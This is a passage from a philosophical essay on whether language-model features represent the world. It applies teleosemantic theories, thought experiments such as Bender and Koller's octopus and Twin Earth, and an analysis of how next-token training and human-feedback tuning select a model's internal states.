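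The outcome then depends on whether the surface's colour is more natural than the feature of the light. Schulte could say that it is, because being the brightest region is a relation among regions, while a surface's colour belongs to the surface alone. Balthazar replies that some relations, such as distance, are among the most natural properties, and that the chemistry of colour shows it to be relational too. An electron absorbs light only if the light's energy matches the gap between its present energy level and a vacant one, so a substance with gaps of 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts absorbs light of those energies and reflects the rest. Reflectance itself doesn't sound relational, but very different physical structures can give a surface the same disposition to affect light. This makes reflectance look disjunctive, which is what Schulte wanted to avoid.

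The objection is most convincing for the simple mechanism. "The brightest region in view" is a short description, but a real visual system combines many cues, and it would take much longer to describe what the light has in common across all the system's successes. The more elaborate the mechanism, the easier it is to argue that the surface is the simpler candidate. Balthazar would answer that realistic surfaces are also far more complicated than his examples, and that counting relations is not a promising way to compare the surface with the light.

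### What the user of the state needs

Millikan's rule starts instead with whatever uses the state. Artiga illustrates it in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* with a set of dragonfly neurons that stay silent until a small target, about 1 or 2 degrees across, moves in a particular direction through the right part of the dragonfly's view. Their activity sends the dragonfly on an interception course, and it catches its prey about 95% of the time. The neurons produce a signal, and the motor system consumes it. On Millikan's theory, the signal is about whatever condition explains how its consumer did its job in the past. The job here is to catch something to digest. The dragonfly's past catches succeeded because there was a mosquito where it flew, so the signal is about a mosquito.

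It might seem that the light pattern on the retina explains the catches as well, because without it the neurons would have stayed silent and the dragonfly would not have moved. Artiga reports how the theory deals with this. We hold fixed that the signal is there, and ask what else had to be the case for the consumer to succeed. In terms of probabilities,

P(catch | signal, mosquito, light pattern) = P(catch | signal, mosquito).

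Once the signal and the mosquito are present, the light pattern makes no further difference to whether the dragonfly catches its prey. If there is no mosquito, the dragonfly catches nothing, whatever the light pattern was.

Millikan's question is about the motor system, which begins its work when the signal arrives. A separate mechanism produces the signal. This is a reason to hold the signal fixed, though a sceptic may suspect that doing so is just a way to get the answer Millikan wants.

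The rule gives the same result for the toad. When its T5(2) cells are active, its snap gets it a meal if there is a worm in front of it and fails if an experimenter has projected a worm-shaped pattern onto its retina. The rule also excludes links that are too far from the toad, because once the worm is there, the worm's mother makes no difference to whether the toad catches it. None of the rules based only on causes excludes the links at both ends of the chain so easily.

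Millikan's theory does less well at saying which property of the worm or the mosquito the state represents. The dragonfly succeeded partly because the mosquito was nutritious, but also because it was small and not poisonous. Artiga borrows an idea from the philosopher Manolo Martínez, who identified content with a cluster of properties that some mechanism in nature keeps together. Martínez's theory makes no use of consumers, and Artiga objects that it therefore can't exclude the light patterns. Artiga keeps Millikan's consumers and adds that, of all the properties that explain their success, the state represents the one that best explains why the others go together. On this rule the dragonfly's state represents a mosquito, because being a mosquito explains why the prey is small and nutritious, and not the other way around.

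Neander would probably still object. In the potassium case, the toad's body needs the potassium, and the insect's colour is no use once the snap is under way. Millikan's rule therefore makes a property the toad cannot see part of what it represents, or at least a strong candidate. That counts against the rule only if one shares Neander's view that perception is about what an animal can see.

### Success at a task

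Shea begins with disputes in psychology that continue after everyone agrees about the behaviour, such as whether infants represent other people's beliefs or only keep track of what people do. Settling such a dispute requires a theory of content that works from established facts about what a system responds to and how it behaves. Shea sets aside beliefs, desires and conscious states as harder cases, and offers his theory for the simpler states that underlie them.

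The theory has two steps. The first is to identify the system's task, which is an outcome that the system brings about reliably in varied circumstances and that some process has stabilised. That process can be natural selection, the organism's own survival (an animal that finds food lives to go on finding it), or learning with feedback. Learning is the obvious one to consider for an artificial network, because it lets a system acquire a task without ancestors.

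The second step is to ask which relation between the system's internal states and the world explains its success at the task. The relation may be a correlation, as it is for the toad. It may also be a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among internal states mirror relations among external things, but this counts only if the system uses it. Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a brain region in which particular cells become active when the rat is in particular places. If links between cells mirror distances between places, and the rat uses those links to plan a route, the correspondence helps explain how it gets home.

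Shea requires the explanation to be "unmediated". T5(2) activity in toads correlates with worm-shaped patterns on the retina, but this correlation helps explain how toads get fed only because the patterns correlate with worms. The correlation between T5(2) activity and worms explains feeding without that further step, so under this rule the cells are about worms.

The difficulty is that selection stabilised several outcomes at once. When a toad snaps at a worm, it catches a small moving thing, swallows a worm and gets nourishment, and the content of its midbrain cells may depend on which of these we call the task. Shea asks how much determinacy is appropriate, so he need not give one exact answer for every system. This seems reasonable for a toad's midbrain, since nothing the toad does would show that its cells meant "worm" and not "food". It would be less reasonable for a human thought,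 where the distinction plainly matters.

A second difficulty affects every rule that appeals to a system's past, including those of Neander, Schulte and Millikan. If a chance event assembled an exact physical copy of a toad, the copy would have no history, so under these rules its active cells would at first be about nothing, even as it snapped up a worm. Shea's rule, which also appeals to history, lets the copy acquire content quickly, because the copy would soon begin to survive and learn by its own behaviour.

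### What each rule would need to know about a model

Philosophers devised these rules for animals and people, so applying them to a language model requires some substitutions. Training can stand in for evolution or learning, and the layers after a feature can stand in for the mechanism that makes the toad snap. A model that receives only text poses a problem for Fodor's rule, because cats can affect its features only through words.

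| Rule | Kind of fact that decides | The "cat" feature is about cats if |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | The routes that converge on the feature | passages with no wording in common activate it, and further training can keep adding new kinds of passage |
| Fodor | Which causal connections to the feature depend on which others | the words' power to activate it depends on the cats' power to do so, and not the reverse |
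| Neander | What training rewarded | training favoured responding to cats by responding to words, so that cats are among the candidates |
| Schulte | The routes that converge on the feature, and how far they varied in training | it stayed the same while the wording varied, and no equally natural property of the text was present every time |
| Millikan | What later processing does with the feature | later layers have succeeded in using it because of how things stood with cats, and not only because of how people write |
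| Shea | What training rewarded, and what later processing does with the feature | its relation to cats explains the success that training reinforced, without a further step through what people write |

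## Thought experiments about systems that have only text

Each of these rules depends on some connection between the model and cats, and a model that receives only text is connected to cats only through what people have written about them. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system could learn meaning from text alone, and they illustrated the argument with a story about an octopus.

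### The octopus

Two English speakers live on neighbouring desert islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one castaway will answer the other. It then cuts the cable and answers in that castaway's place.

Bender and Koller expected the octopus to manage small talk. They thought it would fail when the other castaway described a coconut catapult and asked for advice, because it has never come across a coconut and can only imitate the replies that followed similar messages in the past. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, doubt this prediction, since language models often give plausible answers to such questions. In their version of the story, the castaways may never notice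 the switch. This makes the octopus more like a current model but removes the only observable failure, leaving just the intuition that its messages, however sensible they look, mean nothing until a castaway interprets them.

The intuition depends on a premise about contact. The octopus isn't cut off from coconuts altogether, because the castaways handled them and wrote about them, and their messages shaped whatever state the octopus now has for "coconut":

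coconut → castaway's thought → message → signal in the cable → octopus's internal state

This chain has the same structure as the one from a cat to a feature. The story rules out the coconut as the thing represented only if we assume that a state must be in direct causal contact with a thing to represent it, which would imply that nobody alive has thoughts about Julius Caesar.

The octopus also couldn't pick out a coconut from a pile of fruit, but its state could still be about coconuts. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam that shows why. Some people can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", we take the remark to be false, and it could only be false if "beech", as this person uses it, refers to beeches.

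Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between an expression and what someone intends to communicate by it, so the octopus's messages lack meaning if the octopus doesn't intend the right thing by them. But a state can have content without that intention. The toad's T5(2) cells represent something, whether a worm or a pattern on its retina, although the toad isn't trying to communicate. So someone could accept that a model's sentences mean nothing in Bender and Koller's sense and still think that its "cat" feature is about cats.

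### The sensorigraph

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad raised a similar worry about older AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. He compared them to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where looking up one word leads only to other Chinese words. He proposed solving this by connecting the symbols to sensory representations.

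Coelho Mollo and Millière argue against this remedy with an imaginary brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything its host perceives and every movement the host makes. Millions of people receive one at birth. Engineers cut the recordings into clips of perhaps five seconds and train a network to predict each clip from the ones before it, much as a language model predicts the next token. Given a recording of a few moments from someone's life, the trained network could extend it indefinitely, and nobody could tell the result from a real recording.

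The network's state for the word "football" would be closely tied to the sight of a pitch and the movement of a kick. But like a language model, the network has never had contact with a football. It has only recordings from its hosts, who did the kicking.

The example separates two things that people call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding is a representation's connection to sensory or motor representations inside the same system. Referential grounding is whatever connects a representation to the thing in the world it is about. The sensorigraph network has all the sensorimotor grounding we could want, but its football state might still be about footballs, people's experiences of footballs, or a pattern in the recordings. Connecting the word to an image inside the system doesn't settle this, because we would still have to say what the image is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same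 objection to other relations called grounding, such as those between one word and another, or between a word and a database entry.

The recordings do help, since they carry far more information about the world than text does. The paper places language models, models trained on images and the sensorigraph network on a continuum. The recordings would also give more material for applying Dretske's and Schulte's rules, because the looks and sounds of a football vary enormously. So the thought experiment separates sensory richness from reference, but a different argument is needed to show that a model without the sensory data has reference.

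### Uranium and testimony

Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet their thoughts and statements about it are about uranium. They learned of it from teachers and newspapers, whose own knowledge was mostly second-hand too, but these chains of testimony lead back to people who worked with it. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if such a chain is enough for a person to think and talk about uranium, it can be enough for a model, because the training text contains many cases of people telling one another things and the model extends those chains.

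A model's states would then get their content from human beings. The reply is that this explains only how the states came to have content, whereas the dispute is over whether they have any when nobody is interpreting them. A student learns about uranium from her teachers, but her thoughts are about uranium whether or not anyone interprets them.

On this account, the chain of testimony meets only one of two conditions. The state must also have acquired, through selection or learning, the function of carrying its information, and the account relies mainly on fine-tuning to meet this condition.

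A harder objection is that the student has handled other metals, felt heat and been ill, and can build her idea of uranium out of these experiences, while a model has to borrow everything. In a 2026 post on the philosophy site Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that this complete dependence on human go-betweens is a substantial difference from the biological case. It also leaves a gap in the argument, because the fact that people borrow some of their contents doesn't show that a system could borrow all of them.

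Still, the student's experience of other metals doesn't explain why her thought is about uranium in particular. She may know only that it is a heavy, dangerous metal, which is also true of lead. The chain of testimony singles out uranium. First-hand experience may be necessary for having thoughts, but it doesn't seem to determine which link in the causal chain a thought is about.

Another objection is that words often occur when the things they name are absent. A toad's cells usually become active when a worm is there, but people write "cat" on trains and in offices, so the word is poor evidence that a cat is nearby.

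But it may be better to measure information about cats in general than whether a cat was nearby. People write that cats purr far more often than they write that cats bark because cats do purr, whether or not one is in the room, so a large body of text can carry a good deal of this information. Coelho Mollo and Millière find that even word order can reflect the world. "Veni, vidi, vici" gives the events in the order they happened, as stories usually do.

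If this reply is right, the feature is more like the concept a person uses to think about cats when none are around. It is not a detector like the toad's cells, because its activation on a given occasion doesn't indicate any particular cat. Shea set beliefs and desires aside as harder cases, so the theories that work best for toads offer less guidance here.

### Words with a history

Suppose that ants crawling through sand happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts you the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it, but the ants haven't said anything that could be wrong.

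Mandelkern and Linzen, who adapt Putnam's ants, ask what makes the difference. Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short, false sentence about him, so everything he believes about Peano is false, apart from trivial beliefs such as that people call the man "Peano". His one substantial belief is true of Gödel, so if beliefs determined reference, his message would be about Gödel and would be true. But the message is false, so "Peano" in it refers to Peano. The word refers to him because Luke picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano.

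Putnam's best-known example makes the same point about kinds of things. Twin Earth is an imaginary planet that looks like ours, except that the liquid in its lakes is XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets could have had matching beliefs about what they called "water". But "water" referred to H₂O on Earth and XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been around when they learned and used the word.

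If this is how reference works, a language model receives more than the form of language. It receives words that already have histories, and a word's history can fix what it refers to even when the person using it knows nothing about the referent. A model that outputs Luke's sentence would then have produced a false sentence about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved this. The conclusion requires the model to be part of the linguistic community, as Luke is and the ants aren't, and their main evidence for that is that models use language in ordinary ways. They also restrict the claim to the words in a model's output, and leave open whether the model itself refers to anything.

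### From the word to the feature

If reference comes from a history of public use, the word "cat" refers because a community has used it. No community has used a feature, so a feature would have to inherit its reference from the word.

Luke's case shows that this can happen in people. When he reads the sentence, he forms a belief that gets its reference from a word. Like his message, the belief is false because it is about Peano.

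A causal history that leads back to cats doesn't automatically make an internal state about cats. A spelling checker might go into a particular state whenever it meets the letters c-a-t. Nearly every "cat" it receives comes from an English speaker and refers to cats, so the state is causally connected to cats through a community of speakers. But it would be odd to say that the state is about the animal. The program uses the state only to compare strings of letters, so if the state has any content, that content is about spelling.

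Luke differs from the spelling checker in what he can do with the state afterwards. He can wonder whether Peano was Italian, or take his belief back when someone mentions Gödel. So the borrowed history may supply cats as a candidate for what a feature is about, but to choose between cats and the word "cat", we need to look at how the model uses the feature. Millikan's and Shea's rules depend on facts about this kind of use.

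If a feature got its content from a word, it would also be unclear which word. "Cat" and "tabby" refer to different groups of animals, and the history of each word doesn't determine what a feature that is active on both is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a model's states may not match human concepts at all. If so, the word "cat" in a model's output could refer to cats because of its history in English, while the state that produced it was about something English has no word for.

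### Intentions and trust

Saul Kripke, one of the founders of the view that reference depends on history, describes someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. The owner got the name from a community that uses it for the emperor, but is talking about the aardvark. Kripke concluded that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person they got it from.

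Hattangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, build on this requirement. They argue that a sentence such as "A bat is stuck in the window" has a definite meaning only because the speaker has one kind of bat in mind, and that language models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen had already argued that any intention needed for reference must be very slight, something like an intention to speak as the community does. Hattangadi and Schoubye agree that the intentions can be implicit, but they deny that a general intention could settle which kind of bat is meant, or that models have even implicit intentions.

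Some of their reasons are weak. They point out that the letters b-a-t get the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true at the network's input, but attention can make the vectors differ in later layers. They also argue that models are trained from start to finish to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs they had would be about tokens. Millière and Buckner warn against this kind of inference from the training objective to the finished system.

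Their account of implicit intention is more useful than their case against models. In their version of the story, Lucy reads about Peano on a web page. She defers to the page's author because she acquired a concept of Peano from reading it, can combine that concept with others, and is disposed to use the name to express the result. Researchers can similarly ask whether a model formed a state by processing text about Peano, whether that state combines with others, and whether it explains the model's output of "Peano". Whether such a state would count as a concept of Peano rather than a representation of his name is the distality problem again. An argument that models lack implicit intentions can't settle that problem if it has to assume an answer to it.

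Hattangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community that speaks English*, a language with the grammar of English but a very different interpretation. If the statistics of the text stayed the same, a model trained on it would have the same weights, so they conclude that models are sensitive to statistics and not to meaning. Someone persuaded by Twin Earth can agree about the weights without accepting that conclusion. Two networks with identical weights could have "water" features about different liquids, just as two people's matching beliefs could be, and examining either network by itself would not reveal the difference.

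Changing the interpretation while holding the text fixed is also hard. If "cats" meant dogs in English*, people would write "cats bark". For "cats purr" to stay common, either dogs would have to purr or the whole community would have to write falsehoods. Either way, the example changes more than the language, and the second case breaks the connection between text and fact that the testimony argument relies on.

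A person who learns something from a teacher normally takes the teacher's word for it, which raises the further question of whether a model can learn from testimony like this. Hattangadi and Schoubye note that if a model's outputs assert nothing, they aren't testimony. Their point is about the model as a speaker, but in the uranium argument the model is a listener. It is an unusual listener, because pre-training penalizes prediction errors in the same way on a chemist's report and on a comic in which uranium gives the hero special powers. Nothing in that procedure resembles trusting one source over another.

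However, I don't think reference depends on trust. Trust affects what a reader ends up believing or knowing, but a reader who doesn't believe a word of the web page about Peano is still thinking about Peano when they think "Peano never proved that".

### Ancestry and coupling

In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, an article from 2026 in a journal issue dated 2023, Cojocariu (2023) accepts that a causal chain leads from the world to a model's weights but denies that it is the right kind of chain, writing that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling." A frog's cells stop firing when the fly is taken away, but no fire controls the states a model forms that mirror how people write about fire. Fires are only among the remote causes of those states.

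The distinction is real, but as a test for content it rules out too much. Peano is long dead, so no thought about him now varies with his presence, yet people's thoughts can still be about him. Cojocariu responds that people's use of language rests on earlier, non-linguistic encounters. A child encounters cats before learning the word "cat", and the word attaches to what those encounters left behind. Models, he argues, begin with words about words and can't work backwards to the encounters. This develops the point that a model borrows everything, but like that point, it doesn't explain how encounters with cats and dogs make a later thought be about Peano and not Gödel.

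His comparison with pictures is less convincing. He writes that a photograph preserves the layout and colours of a cat, yet no one would say it refers to the cat. But people do say it is a photograph of the cat, and being "of" something is closer to the kind of content at issue than reference is. He then likens language models to an AI-generated picture that had no contact with any cat, although he grants that the text that shaped a model's states came from people who had encountered the things they wrote about.

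Cojocariu's last example is a group of settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language begins to change at once, because "outside" now means a lethal near-vacuum and things weigh about two-fifths of what they did. The model's associations don't change, so it still suggests stepping outside for some fresh air. He concludes that its states track text about a world rather than the world itself. But a person who had read only old books about Earth might give the same advice, and we would say that this person had true beliefs about Earth and was misapplying them. The model's advice is equally consistent with its states being about Earth and with their being about what people on Earth used to write.

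## What training rewards: the next word, human approval or the facts

On theories that tie content to function, whether a model's states are about Earth or about what people on Earth write depends on what training selected those states to do. This is easier to investigate in a model than in a toad, whose evolution nobody observed. Developers choose the quantity that training minimises and know what data they used, so we can look at the formula for that quantity and ask what it could have selected for.

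### The next word

Take the phrase "The capital of Australia is". The capital is Canberra, but Sydney is larger and more famous, and some writers get it wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that 70% of the training passages containing this phrase continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". If a model gives "Canberra" a probability of p and "Sydney" a probability of 1 − p, its average penalty is

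−0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p).

The penalty is smallest, at 0.61, when the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.7. If the model gave it a probability of 0.99, the penalty would be 1.39, more than twice as high.

Training lowers the penalty by adjusting the score that the model gives each possible token. The adjustment is proportional to

(1 if the token came next, 0 if it did not) − P(token).

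When a passage continues with "Sydney", training raises the score for "Sydney" and lowers the score for "Canberra". Neither change depends on where the Australian parliament sits. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams (2025) argues that if the most likely continuation of a passage is false, pre-training isn't sensitive to its falsehood and so doesn't select against producing it.

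Facts still affect the penalty, because they affect what people write. Developers strengthen this influence when they choose the training text. Ruyant's *What do Large Language Models Represent?* describes how they remove duplicate paragraphs, pages containing blacklisted words, and pages that an automatic filter scores as low in quality because they don't resemble trusted sources such as Wikipedia. Such a filter would probably remove more passages that name Sydney as Australia's capital than passages that name Canberra, although it measures resemblance and not truth.

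The model also uses the rest of the passage to make its prediction. An almanac will almost always give "Canberra" as Australia's capital, and a child's homework will do so less often, so a model that picks up signs of who is writing is penalized less than one that doesn't. Pre-training therefore rewards sensitivity to writers and their mistakes as well as to facts about capitals.

### Human ratings

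Fine-tuning usually begins with instruction tuning, in which developers train the model to reproduce good responses to a set of instructions. It uses the same penalty as pre-training, but on better examples.

Preference tuning works differently. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, the developers have the model write several responses to each of a set of prompts, including factual questions with one true answer. Human raters compare the responses according to written criteria such as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. The developers then train a second network, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each response a score r, usually fitted so that

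P(rater prefers response A to response B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ again turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The reward model can then score responses that no person has read. Finally, the developers adjust the language model to raise its average score, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If β sets the size of that penalty, the ideal result is

P_new(response) ∝ P_old(response) × exp(r / β).

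Suppose the original model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.3, and that β is 1. If the raters' choices lead the reward model to score "Canberra" 2 points higher, its probability rises to about 0.95. If the raters had all believed that Sydney was the capital, and "Sydney" had scored 2 points higher instead, its probability would have risen from 0.3 to about 0.76. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred responses more probable than the rejected ones, but it depends on the raters' choices just as much.

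Hattangadi and Schoubye argue that a model could at most have beliefs about tokens, partly because fine-tuning proceeds in much the same way as pre-training. That description of fine-tuning is fair for instruction tuning but not for preference tuning, where there is no correct next token to compare with the model's prediction, and a response can earn a high score even if nobody has ever written anything like it.

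### Warsaw and Kraków

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function is to predict the next token, and a model performs it well or badly according to the text alone. Ultimate functions are the broader goals that a model achieves by predicting tokens, such as describing the world accurately. ("Proximate" describes a function here, and has nothing to do with which link is nearest to the feature.)

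Their main argument is that preference tuning gives a model an ultimate function that involves the world. They imagine judges who rank responses only by how much truth and how little falsehood they contain. Training then strengthens whatever internal states help the model produce true responses, and those states acquire the function of carrying information about the relevant facts. Errors don't count against this, because a false answer would be a failure to perform the function. They limit the claim to subjects on which the ratings emphasised accuracy.

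Williams reaches a similar conclusion from Shea's idea that a system's task depends on which outcomes some process has stabilised. He thinks that a model with only pre-training has the task of predicting words, while one that has also had human feedback can have the task of giving true answers. In his example, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but for a while the news doesn't spread and most people go on writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that isn't retrained also goes on answering "Warsaw". It now fails if its task is to name the capital, but it still succeeds if its task is to give the most probable next word, since the text hasn't changed.

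The ratings introduce a third standard, which becomes visible if we ask what raters who haven't heard the news would approve.

| Standard of success | "Warsaw" after the move | "Kraków" after the move |
|---|---|---|
| Matches what people usually write next | succeeds | fails |
| Wins approval from raters who haven't heard | succeeds | fails |
| Matches the facts | fails | succeeds |

The example separates the facts from the other two standards, but it doesn't separate predicting the next word from getting human approval. For that we need something that people often write but don't believe. "The cow jumped over the" nearly always continues with "moon", but a rater would mark down a model that claimed a cow had actually jumped over the moon.

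*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, defends the reading in the middle row for fine-tuned models. It argues that language models have trouble meeting teleosemantics' requirement of a selection history. It concludes that features in pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (how often words appear near one another), and that fine-tuning redirects them towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. The paper doesn't infer that models lack understanding, because it denies that understanding requires states about the world.

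### Facts or raters' beliefs

To tell whether training rewards matching the facts or matching the raters' beliefs, we can look at cases where the two differ. A model gets the full reward for a false answer that its rater believes, but not for a true answer that its rater disbelieves. A toad that snaps at a worm-shaped projection, by contrast, stays hungry however convincing the projection was. Under Shea's theory, the relevant relation is the one that explains the model's success without a further step, and that seems to be the match between its answers and the raters' beliefs. Matching the facts earns approval only because raters usually know the facts.

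But this argument may give the wrong answer about a dog trained to find explosives. The dog gets a treat when its handler thinks it has found some, so a false alert that the handler believes earns the same treat as a correct one. Yet few people would say that the dog's state is about the handler's opinions. Reward can depend on a human judgement without the trained state being about that judgement.

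The dog's nose, however, responds to explosives whatever the handler thinks. The model has no such separate source of information, because its training text depends on what the writers thought, and its ratings depend on what the raters thought. When nearly everyone is wrong about something, pre-training and fine-tuning push the model towards the same mistake.

Raters can also look things up. If a rater checks an atlas before choosing between "Canberra" and "Sydney", the reward depends on the atlas and, through it, on which city is the capital. This makes ratings better evidence for a world-involving function than raw text is, because checking corrects common errors in what people write. But the atlas still affects the reward only through the rater's belief. When a program checks an answer by running code, the reward doesn't depend on a rater's belief, so the argument for a world-involving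 function is simpler.

The developers' instructions might set the standard instead. Developers ask raters to prefer true responses, and would regard a rater who rewarded "Sydney" as having made a mistake. A thermometer's function is to show the temperature even if the factory calibrated it badly, and a model's function might likewise be to give true answers even if its raters erred. This gives the answer that Coelho Mollo and Millière want, but it bases the model's function on its designers' intentions. They set out to show that a model's states have content without anyone's interpretation, and a function based on intentions is not obviously independent of interpretation.

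Cojocariu similarly objects that a language model's selection history gets its connection to the world from human raters. He adds that teleosemantics became credible by explaining animals that feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when the selection is for adequate language. Coelho Mollo and Millière can answer the first objection as they did in the uranium case. The second is harder to answer because it concerns which kind of success was selected for. A toad that fails to represent worms goes hungry regardless of anyone's opinion.

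Fine-tuning may also change a feature less than the word "redirects" suggests. The formula for the ideal result multiplies the original probabilities rather than replacing them, and the penalty for moving too far from the original behaviour favours leaving most of the model as it was. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in their Brains Blog post that states which help the model produce true answers persist through fine-tuning because of the information they carry. Some probably do. But a feature for nineteenth-century lighthouses, for example, might persist because no rater ever judged a response that depended on it, and then its survival would not be evidence about its function. A feature that the ratings did affect would have been shaped by both pretraining and fine-tuning, and if function depends on history, it could well have both functions, like the toad's visual mechanism.

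### What prediction alone might select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pre-training by itself can sometimes give a state a function that involves the world. There are vastly more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. A model could memorise what follows each description, or it could work out the situation and predict from that. The second method needs far fewer parameters. If there were 200 countries and 1,000 ways to ask for a capital, a model that memorised every question would need 200,000 items, while a model that recognised the wordings and stored one answer per country would need only about 1,200. Minimising the prediction penalty is mathematically equivalent to compressing the text as efficiently as possible, so training favours the second method.

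The compression argument is a good reason to expect something more general than memorised sentences, but it is less clear that this would be about capitals. The 200 stored answers could be the actual capitals or the cities people tend to name when asked. These are the same for Poland, but for Australia a compact model of the text would have to store both "Canberra" and "Sydney", along with some indication of who writes which. The argument favours a state that tracks whatever produced the text, and the most direct cause of the text was the writers' beliefs and habits.

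Their best example avoids this difficulty. Researchers trained a small network, Othello-GPT, only to predict moves in transcripts of Othello games. It received neither the rules nor a picture of the board, but it developed internal states that encode which squares the current player holds, which the opponent holds and which are empty. When the researchers changed these states, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

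In Othello, prediction rewards getting the board right because the transcripts contain only legal moves. A model that has the position wrong will give too much probability to moves that never occur. In effect, nobody in the training data is mistaken about the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière recognise that open-ended text is different, and restrict the claim to limited domains. They don't dwell on a further difference, which is that the position in an Othello game follows from the moves and the rules, so a state that tracks the board also tracks a property of the transcript. What people write about cats doesn't determine the facts about cats, which is why the distality problem arises there.

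A model's states might also acquire a function through learning within a prompt. A model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and some research on small models indicates that it does so by a process resembling training, which happens inside the network as it reads. If the task concerns the world, the states that help with it might acquire a function that also concerns the world. But the examples are more text, so the model's success at matching them can still be described as either predicting text or tracking the world. Any such function would also last no longer than the prompt.

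### From the whole model to one feature

Even if we knew what training had selected a whole model to do, we wouldn't yet know what any one of its features is about. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) sets out to refute several sceptical challenges, including the claim that models don't represent the world because they are only trained to predict the next word. That inference is weak whether or not models represent the world. Natural selection favoured toads that survived and bred, but their T5(2) cells represent something the toads needed to detect in order to do that, rather than survival or breeding. Similarly, a model trained only to predict words could contain a feature about cats if detecting cats helped with the prediction.

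The same point limits the argument from fine-tuning. If raters reward a true answer about Australia's capital, training can strengthen the model's internal states about the capital, but it can equally strengthen those that keep the grammar right and the answer short. A model trained to give true answers will therefore still contain many features about tokens.

How training acts on a single feature is not mysterious. For a weight w that helps determine a feature's activity f, training changes the weight in proportion to

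−(∂L/∂f) × (∂f/∂w),

where L is the penalty. The first factor says how the penalty would change if the feature were slightly more active, and the second says how the weight affects that activity. So training strengthens a feature's response to an input when more activity there would have improved the output. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) makes the same point in words, locating the test of a feature in the consequences of the predictions it leads to. That allows selection to act on one feature and not just on the model as a whole. But a feature that tracks cats and one that tracks cat-talk may improve the predictions equally, and then this formula treats them alike.

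Williams describes two models that fit the training record equally well. Suppose the next word in a passage by someone with a poor grasp of geography should be the capital of Australia. One model has a state that corresponds to the real relation between countries and capitals. It starts from "Canberra" and then changes its answer to suit the writer. The other model goes straight from the words on the page to the city that such a writer would probably name. Both output "Sydney" and so succeed at their one task, predicting the next word.

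Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model uses the correspondence between a layer's internal states and the real pairs of countries and capitals, or the correspondence between those states and which words occur together. Researchers would adjust the arrangement of the states to strengthen each correspondence separately. The adjustment that improved the model's performance more would show which correspondence the model uses. This works only where the real pairs differ from the word patterns, as they probably do for Australia and Sydney, or Nigeria and Lagos. The right measure of performance also depends on how the model was trained. For a pre-trained model, an improvement is a more accurate estimate of the next word, even when that word makes the sentence false. For a model trained with human feedback, Williams would count true answers. The same adjustment could in principle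 improve performance by one measure and reduce it by the other.

This experiment also bears on the claim that pre-trained features represent co-occurrence statistics. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly claims that when a model learns that "Paris" occurs with "France" and "capital", it learns a pattern in human language about the world and not a pattern in the world. But as with "cats purr", the pattern in language carries information about the pattern in the world, so we would still need a reason to say that the model learns only the pattern in language.

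It is also odd to say that a single feature represents a statistic. How often "cat" appears near "purr" in the training text is a fixed number, whereas a "cat" feature switches on and off from one passage to the next. If the feature is about text at all, it seems more natural to say that it is about the present passage, perhaps that words like "purr" are likely in it. Relations among features would then correspond to the statistics, or the weights would record them.

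### Models of a corpus

Some philosophers ask what the whole model represents and answer that it represents text. Klein (2025), in *What Do Language Models Model?*, a draft he says he isn't entirely happy with, argues that a language model models its training corpus, not the human abilities that produced it. He argues that human language depends on computations over structures richer than lists, such as trees and graphs, while the transformer design that language models use supports lists at best. This argument has little to do with what training rewards.

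If Klein is right, a model's "cat" feature takes part in a different kind of processing from a person's concept of a cat, but it could still be about cats. Klein says that language models represent the world, and he distinguishes what a system represents from the format in which it does so. A grocery list and a photograph of the same groceries, for example, represent the same things in different formats.

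Ruyant compares a language model to a map, which represents a city because there are norms for its proper use. Someone who tries to find their way around Brussels with a map of Lisbon is misusing a map of Lisbon, whatever they intend. He argues that a language model likewise represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define when they select the training data and fine-tune the model. On his view, a chatbot's response is usually an invented example of an appropriate text.

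That explains why a chatbot's refusal to help build a bomb can be a success even though it describes nothing. But it doesn't settle what features are about. The norms Ruyant has in mind govern how people use a whole model, and no comparable norms apply to a direction in its eleventh layer, which most users don't know exists. A text also often has to be true to be appropriate, so a model could represent the class of appropriate answers about Poland partly by having a state that represents Poland's capital.

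### A network with no history

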